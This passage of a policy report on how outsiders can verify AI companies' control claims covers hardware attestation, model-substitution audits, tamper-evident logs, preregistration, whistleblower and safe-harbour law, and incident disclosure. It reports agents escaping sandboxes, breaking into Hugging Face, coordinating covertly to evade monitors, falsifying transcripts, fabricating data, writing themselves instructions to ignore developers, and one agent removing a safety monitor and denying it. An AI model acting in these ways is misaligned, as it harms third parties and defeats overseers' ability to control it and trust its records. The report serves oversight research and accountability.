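The statement identifies the model only if the hardware measures the model file as well as the program around it. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) notes that some deployments don't do this, and that attestation still requires trusting the hardware vendor. Attackers can sometimes extract secrets from a chip by measuring its power use or timing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can rely on it to enforce rules.

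Companies have begun to pilot the hardware for a related purpose. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) described a "double-blind" test of a proprietary model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, AVERI (where Brundage works) and Singapore's AI safety institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased questions. The testers couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers, so it couldn't prepare the model for the test.

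A company gives up very little secrecy this way, which removes one of the better excuses for refusing outside tests. But the protected hardware was in Google's own cloud, so the test still requires some trust in Google. The pilot also didn't establish that customers get the model that was tested. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes establishing this by running safety tests inside trusted hardware, so that users as well as auditors can verify the results.

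Without attestation, a tester can compare a service's answers with those the claimed model would give. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test for checking companies that host open-weight models and might save money by quietly answering some requests with a cheaper model. The test has to tolerate differences between honest hosts, such as how much randomness they allow in the choice of words.

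Suppose a host claims to offer Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The tester sends 200 ordinary prompts, runs a separate copy of Qwen, and calculates how surprising each response would be if Qwen had written it. The surprise of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that Qwen gave it, and adding these up gives the surprise of the whole response. The score is then

*z* = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

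The tester adjusts the assumed randomness until the 200 scores average about zero, which cancels most of the effect of the host's settings. Any response that still scores above 3 is suspicious, but honest set-ups produce a few of these, so the test raises an alarm only if there are more than five.

The researchers tried this in simulated audits built from real responses, with a tenth of the answers coming from another model:

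| Model behind a tenth of the answers | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, from an independent host | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer's own platform | 0% | 0% |

None of the 17 honest Qwen hosts with standard set-ups set off the alarm in more than 0.2% of audits. If one host in 20 were cheating with the independently hosted older release, 1,000 audits of 200 requests each would produce about 35 correct alarms and at most two false ones, and would miss about 15 cases of cheating. When nine standard hosts of Google's Gemma and a setting with short answers are included, the worst false-alarm rate for any of the 26 standard hosts was 6.9%.

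An alarm is therefore fairly strong evidence that something is different, but a pass is much weaker evidence that nothing is, as the last row of the table shows. The difference may also be innocent. For example, one host that openly adds its own instructions to every request set off the alarm in 99% of audits with ordinary requests. Even an innocent difference would be worth knowing about when checking a control claim, because the claim covers one particular configuration.

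Each audit costs less than 16 cents in API charges and takes a few minutes on one processor. However, the tester needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't run the test on Claude or GPT unless Anthropic or OpenAI shares them. A dishonest host might also recognise the test and send those requests to the claimed model, so *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

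All these methods address only one part of a control claim, the system and version it covers. They can also mislead if a product openly combines several models, as Fable 5.2 does by having an older model answer blocked requests.

### Are the safeguards switched on?

A guardrail is a program that checks an agent's messages or actions and can block them. Jin and colleagues used attestation to prove that an agent's guardrail had run before the user received a response. They tried changing the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response, and the user's check caught every attempt. Responses took 25% to 38% longer. The server cost 19 cents an hour, 18 times as much as an ordinary one.

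The agent's instructions can stay secret, but the guardrail has to be public so that users can compute its hash. A frontier developer might reasonably refuse to publish its best filters, because attackers could practise getting past them. A dishonest agent developer could also practise getting past a public guardrail, and then truthfully advertise that the guardrail was running.

Jin and colleagues warn that proving a guardrail is in place doesn't prove that a system is safe. One of the guardrails they used, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of the unsafe content in their test. It also ran outside the protected hardware. The attested program sent each message to an outside service that was supposed to pass it to Llama Guard, so the user still had to trust that the right model answered.

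The method is a research prototype. For the broker's mail agent, it could prove that every email passed through a permission check running the published code. It couldn't show that the agent had no other way to send email, or that a manager would notice a problem in time to press the button.

### Are the logs complete and true?

Engineers make a log tamper-evident by chaining its entries with hashes. In the *aiAuthZ* (2026) design, each entry has a number, its contents, the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash, computed from the other three. If somebody alters entry 40, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41, and anyone who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch.

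Whoever controls the log can still alter an entry and recompute every hash after it. They can also delete the most recent entries, because the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, as *BioFirewall* (2026) points out. The solution is for the company to regularly deposit the latest hash and the number of entries with an outsider. The outsider can then detect changes to anything logged before the last deposit, without having to see any entries.

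*NovaFabric* (2026) traces the technique to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A related system, Certificate Transparency, already operates across the internet to expose false website certificates. Working prototypes and draft standards exist for AI agents.

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it has been written. If the agent sends four emails and records three, or records an approval that nobody gave, the chain will still be valid. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) acknowledges this limit and says that completeness isn't one of its goals. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's software kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

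It therefore matters who writes the record, especially since an OpenAI agent has already removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Zhao and colleagues want a second record, kept by a system the agent can't control, such as the mail gateway that every outgoing message passes through. In one of their invented cases, the agent's signed log shows three emails with attachments and the gateway's shows four. The mismatch proves that the agent's log doesn't cover everything sent from the account, but not that the agent sent the fourth email, because a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues would call the claim undecidable for that email and name the record that would have settled it.

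One proven violation refutes a company's claim that every email its AI system sent had approval. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, but it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

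A second record is also less private than a deposited hash, because the gateway may store details of customers' letters. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping only the fields needed to check the claim. Even two complete logs that agree show only what happened, so they can't show whether the stop button works if nobody tried to stop the agent that month.

### Has the company withheld bad results?

A company can mislead people with accurate results by choosing which ones to publish. Suppose the broker's stop button fails once in 100 attempts. A test of 200 attempts then has a 13% chance of finding no failures. If the supplier runs ten such tests, there is a 76% chance that at least one has no failures, and the supplier can publish only that one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a team runs three studies and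 publishes only the one with a positive result. Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings.

Registering tests in advance makes it harder for a company to report only its favorable results. Before a test, the company files a dated public plan stating what it will test, how many attempts it will make and what would count as a failure. If no result appears, outsiders know to ask for it. Leading medical journals have required researchers to register clinical trials since 2005.

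For AI, advance registration is still mostly a proposal. *Reproducibility* (2025) found that AI research venues didn't require it. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals at least ask authors whether they registered their studies, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting AI tests, includes a question about whether a test's developers publicly registered its design before building it.

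A detailed plan could reveal dangerous material, or end up in a model's training data and spoil the test. The company could avoid this by publishing only the plan's hash before the test and releasing the plan afterwards. The registry would then have to count the hashes, because otherwise the company could register ten plans and reveal only the most flattering one. Registration also wouldn't reveal that a company had run the test privately and registered it only after seeing a good result. Outsiders would probably learn of this only from an employee.

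### How well does the law protect employees who speak up?

Employees who report problems can lose their jobs or a lot of money. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

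California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, includes whistleblower protections written for AI developers' staff. The Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that any employee may tell the authorities if they reasonably believe that a large developer has made a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks or how it manages them. This could cover some claims about control, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control and doing enormous harm.

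Employees who deal with critical safety incidents may also report a danger that breaks no law, but only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. The law doesn't cover contractors, who often do safety testing, or outside evaluators. It doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the public. A company that retaliates faces a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, a trivial amount for a frontier developer, although the employee can also sue for damages.

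New York's existing law is broader in one respect, because it protects warnings of significant harm to even one person. In September 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) adds that the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents.

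In August 2026, no federal whistleblower law specifically covered AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger, even if it breaks no law. He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly the same text, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues, who favour the bill, consider it the strongest proposal so far.

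The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report violations anonymously. The EU's protection against retaliation covers such reports from 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, though artificialintelligenceact.eu warns that some member states may be slow to apply it. The protection extends to contractors and suppliers. An employee in California can also use the tool but would not have this protection, according to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025).

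These channels are in use, and they reveal company secrets only to officials. So the public may never hear about a report, and can't conclude from silence that there was nothing to report. Staff also can't report a fault that nobody in the company has noticed.

### What can independent researchers find?

Researchers without special access can at least test the product on sale. They can look for jailbreaks, or start an agent from their own account, tell it to keep working whatever happens, press "stop" and time how long it takes to halt. One late stop would refute a promise that the agent always halts within ten seconds. But researchers can't test models that a company uses only internally, or find out whether its night staff would notice a runaway agent.

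Terms of service can make even this limited testing risky. To find out whether a filter blocks dangerous requests, a researcher has to send some, which may break those terms. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) found that developers often claimed to support independent research without making clear when it would violate their usage policies. Stanford HAI, summarising the paper, says that none of the seven developers examined gave independent researchers comprehensive protection, and that AI companies often suspend researchers who report flaws.

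The paper proposed a safe harbour, a commitment by companies not to punish research done in good faith. HackerOne (2026), which connects businesses with people who look for security flaws, launched one for AI in January. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that companies that adopt it agree to treat good-faith research as authorised and not to take legal action. CyberScoop reports that they also promise to support researchers whom third parties pursue over authorised work, and can advertise their adoption with a banner on their HackerOne profile. Adoption is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can decline to adopt it.

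Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. The Knight Institute describes a proposal by 34 specialists that would combine legal protection with standard flaw reports and a system for coordinating them. A safe harbour requires a company to reveal little, because researchers see only what a paying customer could see. However, publishing a flaw before the company fixes it can help attackers.

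## What does incident disclosure reveal, and what does it hide?

Independent researchers can test the products a company sells, but some of the worst failures of control have happened inside the companies, with models no customer had used. Outsiders learn of these failures if the company tells them, if an employee does, or if someone outside the company is harmed. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face announced the break-in five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible, and for most of that time OpenAI didn't know they were.

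### Who knew about the Hugging Face break-in

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to see what the models could do at full strength. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use.

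Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training leave one another messages and get onto the internet | An internal team at OpenAI sees some of this |
| 27 June | A security tool flags agents probing OpenAI's research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, and advise that the test need not stop |
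| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal software store | Security staff, but the leaders handling the problem don't grasp that agents are communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face notices and cuts them off; OpenAI doesn't notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still doesn't know its part in it |
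| 19 July | An alert reveals odd activity in OpenAI's own network | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models did it | Everyone |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company had told law enforcement. The company didn't know which model was used, but supposed that the attacker had jailbroken a commercial model or was running an unrestricted open-weight one. Victims can describe the damage to their own systems but often can't identify who caused it.

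OpenAI told the public one day after it found out, but finding out took much longer and involved some luck. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's network, which the company describes as separate from the events that led to the break-in. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, that alert would not have gone off. Hugging Face might still have connected the break-in to OpenAI, since its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

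In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". This is true of OpenAI's own network, and the account's next paragraph credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its side. But anyone reading quickly would think OpenAI had detected the break-in.

The warnings from May and June took another month to come out in full, when Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with them. OpenAI published a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day as the technical report. In it, the company admits that a team saw message-board activity in late May and that it should have responded sooner. The summary leaves out the alert of 27 June.

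The technical report shows that on-call staff had identified the message board eight days before the July security incident, could have stopped the test, and let it run. People at OpenAI could therefore observe and interrupt the agents, but they misjudged what they saw, though agents probing a network may not look very strange during a hacking test. The summary omits the staff's earlier discovery and their decision to continue, so its readers would conclude that OpenAI failed to connect some scattered clues.

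OpenAI also took ten days to stop the models completely. It halted the ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving that family of research models. They then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. The difficulty was in confirming that every version was off, not in switching off a model.

The company now expects people responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a better control claim than most, because an auditor could stage an alert and time the response.

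### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI also hosted three outsiders for six days over three visits. Two were METR staff members and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be misaligned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on the same day as OpenAI's report and openly describes the terms of their access.

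OpenAI chose the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and virtually everything the investigators read dated from 7 to 13 July. They agreed on seven questions with the company, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid anything. The last question, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the bad behaviour. It probably had, because 30% to 40% of the software targets in ExploitGym may be impossible to attack in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

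The investigators checked only what the agents did during one week. Everything else was out of scope, including how well the safeguards worked, how far the break-in went and how OpenAI had handled it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what in May and June.

The investigators had planned a two-day visit. At first they had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and its written reasoning), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back, and they finished with about 1,300. They believe the agents in this larger set wrote well over 95% of the messages on the main board that week. If they had left on schedule, they would have relied on a small sample chosen by the company they were investigating.

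METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report gave no such number, though the company confirmed METR's, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's July claim that its models broke in to get the solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the answers within hours of setting up the board. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool this scorer. Better protection for the answers would not have removed that motive.

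This belief also led agents to try to falsify the transcripts. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents succeeded in places, so that the record showed one command when a different one had run. All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials. But its search missed at least one agent known to have done this, so the true share is probably somewhat higher. A skilful falsification would also be harder to spot.

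There were too many transcripts for people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They used about $400,000 in free credits for this, though METR took no payment. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and in one case it played down a plainly deceptive act. They saw no sign that it lied, but say they couldn't be confident they would have noticed.

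Critics mostly blamed OpenAI, saying it had imposed very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. Some wanted Congress to demand the information METR had not been allowed to see. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It allowed the public version to include 30 verbatim passages of the agents' reasoning, while METR's private version had more than 100. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI's own report also omitted the prompt its researchers had given the agents.

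METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where the report says so. It also thinks that bringing in outsiders while a company is still investigating is very valuable, and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI shared far more data than it had first offered, and METR published findings that contradicted the company's account.

The investigators write in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected their judgment calls during drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, but the footnote is direct evidence that the hope of further invitations can influence how a report is written.

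### What came out afterwards

On 4 September, nine days after the two reports, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German-language programming wiki. Researchers searching the internet for traces of unauthorised activity had found more than 15,000 edits by agents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had used the site as a message board for about two months, sharing tips on cheating, hacking and hiding from human monitors.

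OpenAI already knew about the wiki and had not told the public. A spokesperson said the episode had nothing to do with Hugging Face, and so would not have belonged in a report about Hugging Face. That is a fair reason to leave it out of that report, but OpenAI had also said in July that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, and readers could not tell what lesser activity it had found. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, asked whether the episode proved the need for mandatory disclosure.

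Volunteers then looked for more and by 10 September had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this remains unconfirmed. The volunteers can read what an agent posted, but usually can't tell which company was running it.

OpenAI disclosed six more incidents on 16 September, the earliest from the previous October, according to *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). In one incident, an unreleased model kept summaries of its own work and in 27 of them wrote instructions to itself to ignore messages from developers. Another model looked for other people's access keys on the internet and, when it couldn't get the earnings data a user wanted, made the data up. Twice, models uploaded material to public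 websites without asking.

OpenAI also set itself deadlines. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety staff then put on one of three tracks. The company will report a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details of any case. An employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

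This is a real improvement on having no deadlines, and OpenAI adopted it voluntarily. But OpenAI decides which track a case belongs on, and the slowest track covers the cases in which outsiders have the most at stake. The company says it may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating, as it did in July. It would be better if an early notice were required.

Anthropic's experience suggests that deadlines don't solve a larger problem, which is that incidents can go unnoticed for months. Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. By the next day it had found the three cases of Claude getting into real organisations' systems, one of which dated back to April. By the time it made the cases public on 30 July, it had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

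In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in a set that its first search had missed. The four cases involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model. In each test, the instructions said there was no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and that review found no other cases as serious as these.

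The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that a duty to report, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, begins only when a company knows about an incident, and that finding incidents is expensive. A strict deadline could even give a company a reason not to look for them. Anthropic looked anyway, and its reputation suffered somewhat as a result.

It also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had called the cases closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because Claude had apparently thought its targets were part of a simulation. It now says it shouldn't have relied on what Claude wrote to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Mythos 5 had selectively interpreted evidence that the internet was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make that evidence clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it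 might do real harm, but it mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Hugging Face guessed wrong about who was behind the attack, OpenAI about its agents' motive, and Anthropic about what Claude had believed. All three were much more reliable about what had happened than about why. It makes sense to require companies to report the facts of an incident within a few days, but a company that also has to explain the cause by then will probably have to correct itself later.

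### Why a count of incidents misleads

The number of incidents a company discloses is a poor measure of their scale, because companies choose how to divide events into incidents. Anthropic disclosed four cybersecurity incidents, and OpenAI disclosed one, a break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, each with one agent working alone, while OpenAI's involved about 700 agents.

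Even with an agreed definition, the number that reaches the public depends on four things:

*reported incidents = uses × failure rate × share detected × share reported*

Suppose two companies each have an AI system that customers use a million times. Company A's system fails once in 10,000 uses. The company detects 30% of the failures and reports half of those. Company B's system fails half as often, and the company detects 90% of the failures and reports 90% of those.

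| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 50 |
| Detected | 30 | 45 |
| Reported | 15 | about 40 |
| Never made public | 85 | about 10 |

Company B has the safer system and hides far less, but it has almost three times as many public incident reports as Company A. Customers who judged the companies by the number of reports would choose A. If regulators penalized companies based on that number, B would have a reason to report less.

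Trends can mislead in the same way. If Company A raises its detection rate from 30% to 90% and changes nothing else, its reports will rise from 15 to 45. Something like this happened in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched its records and found old incidents. AISI reported its own on 4 August, as Anthropic noted, and Meta also disclosed one. Agents may also have been misbehaving more often as they became more capable, but we can't infer that from the burst of reports, because companies had started looking harder at the same time.

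The German wiki was missing from the public record because OpenAI had not reported it, and the January incident was missing because Anthropic had not detected it. More honest executives would have disclosed the first, but they could not have disclosed an incident their company did not know about.

A company with no reported incidents poses the same problem. The rule of thumb for clean test runs, which caps the plausible failure rate at three divided by the number of runs, also works here if the number of uses is multiplied by the share of failures that would have become public. With Company A's shares, 15% of failures would have become public, so a million uses with no reports count as about 150,000 fully observed uses, and the failure rate could be as high as one in 50,000. If only 1% of failures would have become public, it could be as high as one in 3,300. If nobody knows the shares, a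 clean public record sets no upper limit on the failure rate.

The sum also assumes that a company is equally likely to detect every failure, but the worst failures may be the hardest to detect. New monitors that Anthropic tried out, which read a model's written reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried the company most. The model had reasoned that everything was a simulation, and its reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion. Other safeguards, which can block an action as it happens, did catch the case. OpenAI's agents were working on ways to falsify the record.

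Outsiders could estimate the share of incidents a company detects if it let them compare its internal log with an independent list. If volunteers find ten incidents on public websites, and an auditor discovers that three of them were already in the log, the company probably detects about 30% of incidents of that kind. The estimate is rough, because incidents that leave traces on public websites are easier for everyone to find, but it is better than a guess. The auditor could estimate the share of detected incidents that the company reports by comparing the log with what the company has published.

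Public incident databases don't solve this, and can add errors. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that summarises news reports with AI and has at least three entries about the German wiki. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the events in spring 2024, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Both dates are wrong by years. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines the wiki episode with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would count the wiki episode three times and treat the larger Hugging Face attack as part of it.

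### What aviation does differently

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to land allowed and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

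NASA, the US space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for aviation since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report mistakes and near misses, and NASA removes anything that could identify who reported them and publishes lessons for the industry. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots trust NASA partly because it neither employs nor licenses them.

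*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites incident reporting systems in aviation, healthcare and industry as sources of detailed data on near misses as well as accidents. The AI equivalent of a near miss might be an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox and then goes back in. Whoever was on call at OpenAI on 27 June had more than a near miss to report. An outside body receiving similar reports from several laboratories might have recognised a pattern that staff at one laboratory missed.

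But confidentiality would be harder to keep in AI. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, while only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a description of the agents' message board would have identified OpenAI. Customers also couldn't use confidential reports to decide whether to believe a particular company's control claim. NASA warns that the reports it receives can't be used to work out how common a problem is, since people choose whether to send them.

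In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, investigates serious aviation accidents. It decides what to investigate without needing a company's permission, and it can subpoena records. The airline and the manufacturer help establish the facts because they know the aircraft best, but they don't take part in the analysis or decide the cause. Nobody can use the board's final report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives companies less reason to fight over its wording.

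OpenAI, by contrast, chose the dates, limited the questions and could cut the text. METR had asked for more in a proposal on 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log all incidents in which agents act against people's intentions, and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst. It had already documented 44 such incidents at the four companies in its Frontier Risk Report.

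These investigators would try to explain how a model came to behave as it did. They would run the model in similar situations, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. In the most thorough inquiries, they would retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests starting with a quicker, narrower inquiry to establish the basic facts.

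METR's inquiry at OpenAI was narrower. The investigators could interview researchers and request data, but could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident. Nor could they investigate how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information.

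Even with full access, investigators may not find the cause of an AI incident. After an air crash, they can often find the part that broke or the instruction the crew misread. Anthropic had access to all its own models, data and staff when it looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it could not identify a single root cause. It did find that more alignment training reduced the problem. An independent team might do no better, but it could at least confirm that the company had searched properly and that the proposed remedy worked beyond the case that prompted it.

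Airliners also carry flight recorders that the crew can't rewrite, a protection that AI companies lack. The recorders would be much less useful to investigators if the crew could change them. METR argued in October that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies should treat the tools that record it as critical to security.

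## When is a company legally answerable for a control claim?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight", and alleges that OpenAI misled people. California already had a newer law on frontier AI that bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the complaint's title page cites two older laws that are not about AI.

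A company doesn't break the law in the United States or the European Union just by being wrong about whether an AI system is controllable. A law has to cover that kind of statement, and under several of the most relevant laws only a government can sue.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

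Such a company has to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. It then has to comply with that framework. If the company writes that its engineers can halt any internal agent within ten minutes, and they can't, it has broken the law even if no agent has ever misbehaved. It is hard to imagine what would violate a vaguer commitment, such as a statement that the company takes oversight seriously. The company can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

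The ban on false statements is broader because it isn't limited to official documents. It covers any "materially false or misleading statement" that a developer makes about the catastrophic risks of its frontier models or how it manages them, so a statement in an interview or a blog post could qualify. But the law's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, still applies. A claim that engineers could shut down a model that tried to escape might well be covered. A claim about the insurance broker's stop button would not be, because 1,800 unwanted emails fall far below that threshold.

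The law also exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who relied on competent tests would probably be safe, while one who sincerely believed the claim but had ignored warnings from the on-call staff would have more trouble arguing that it was reasonable.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, raises the objection that the ban gives companies a reason to stop talking about catastrophic risk at all. That may happen in interviews, but with each new frontier model a large developer must still publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

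Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. According to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill, legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption before passing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the section on penalties covers only large ones.

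SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures someone. Another category, for models that deceive their developer to subvert monitoring, comes closer to covering the break-in, because the agents involved tried to falsify their transcripts during a test of hacking, not of deception. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a company can easily argue that it didn't.

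The public can't read even compulsory incident reports, because the state keeps them confidential. It will publish an anonymised summary once a year, starting in 2027. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### The missing risk tiers

The clearest allegation that a company has broken SB 53 concerns loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an analysis by the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies. In May, OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, in which it said it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk, including loss of control, and give the model a tier from one to three for each. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and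 GPT-6 Astra in September, but gave no tiers in any of the three system cards.

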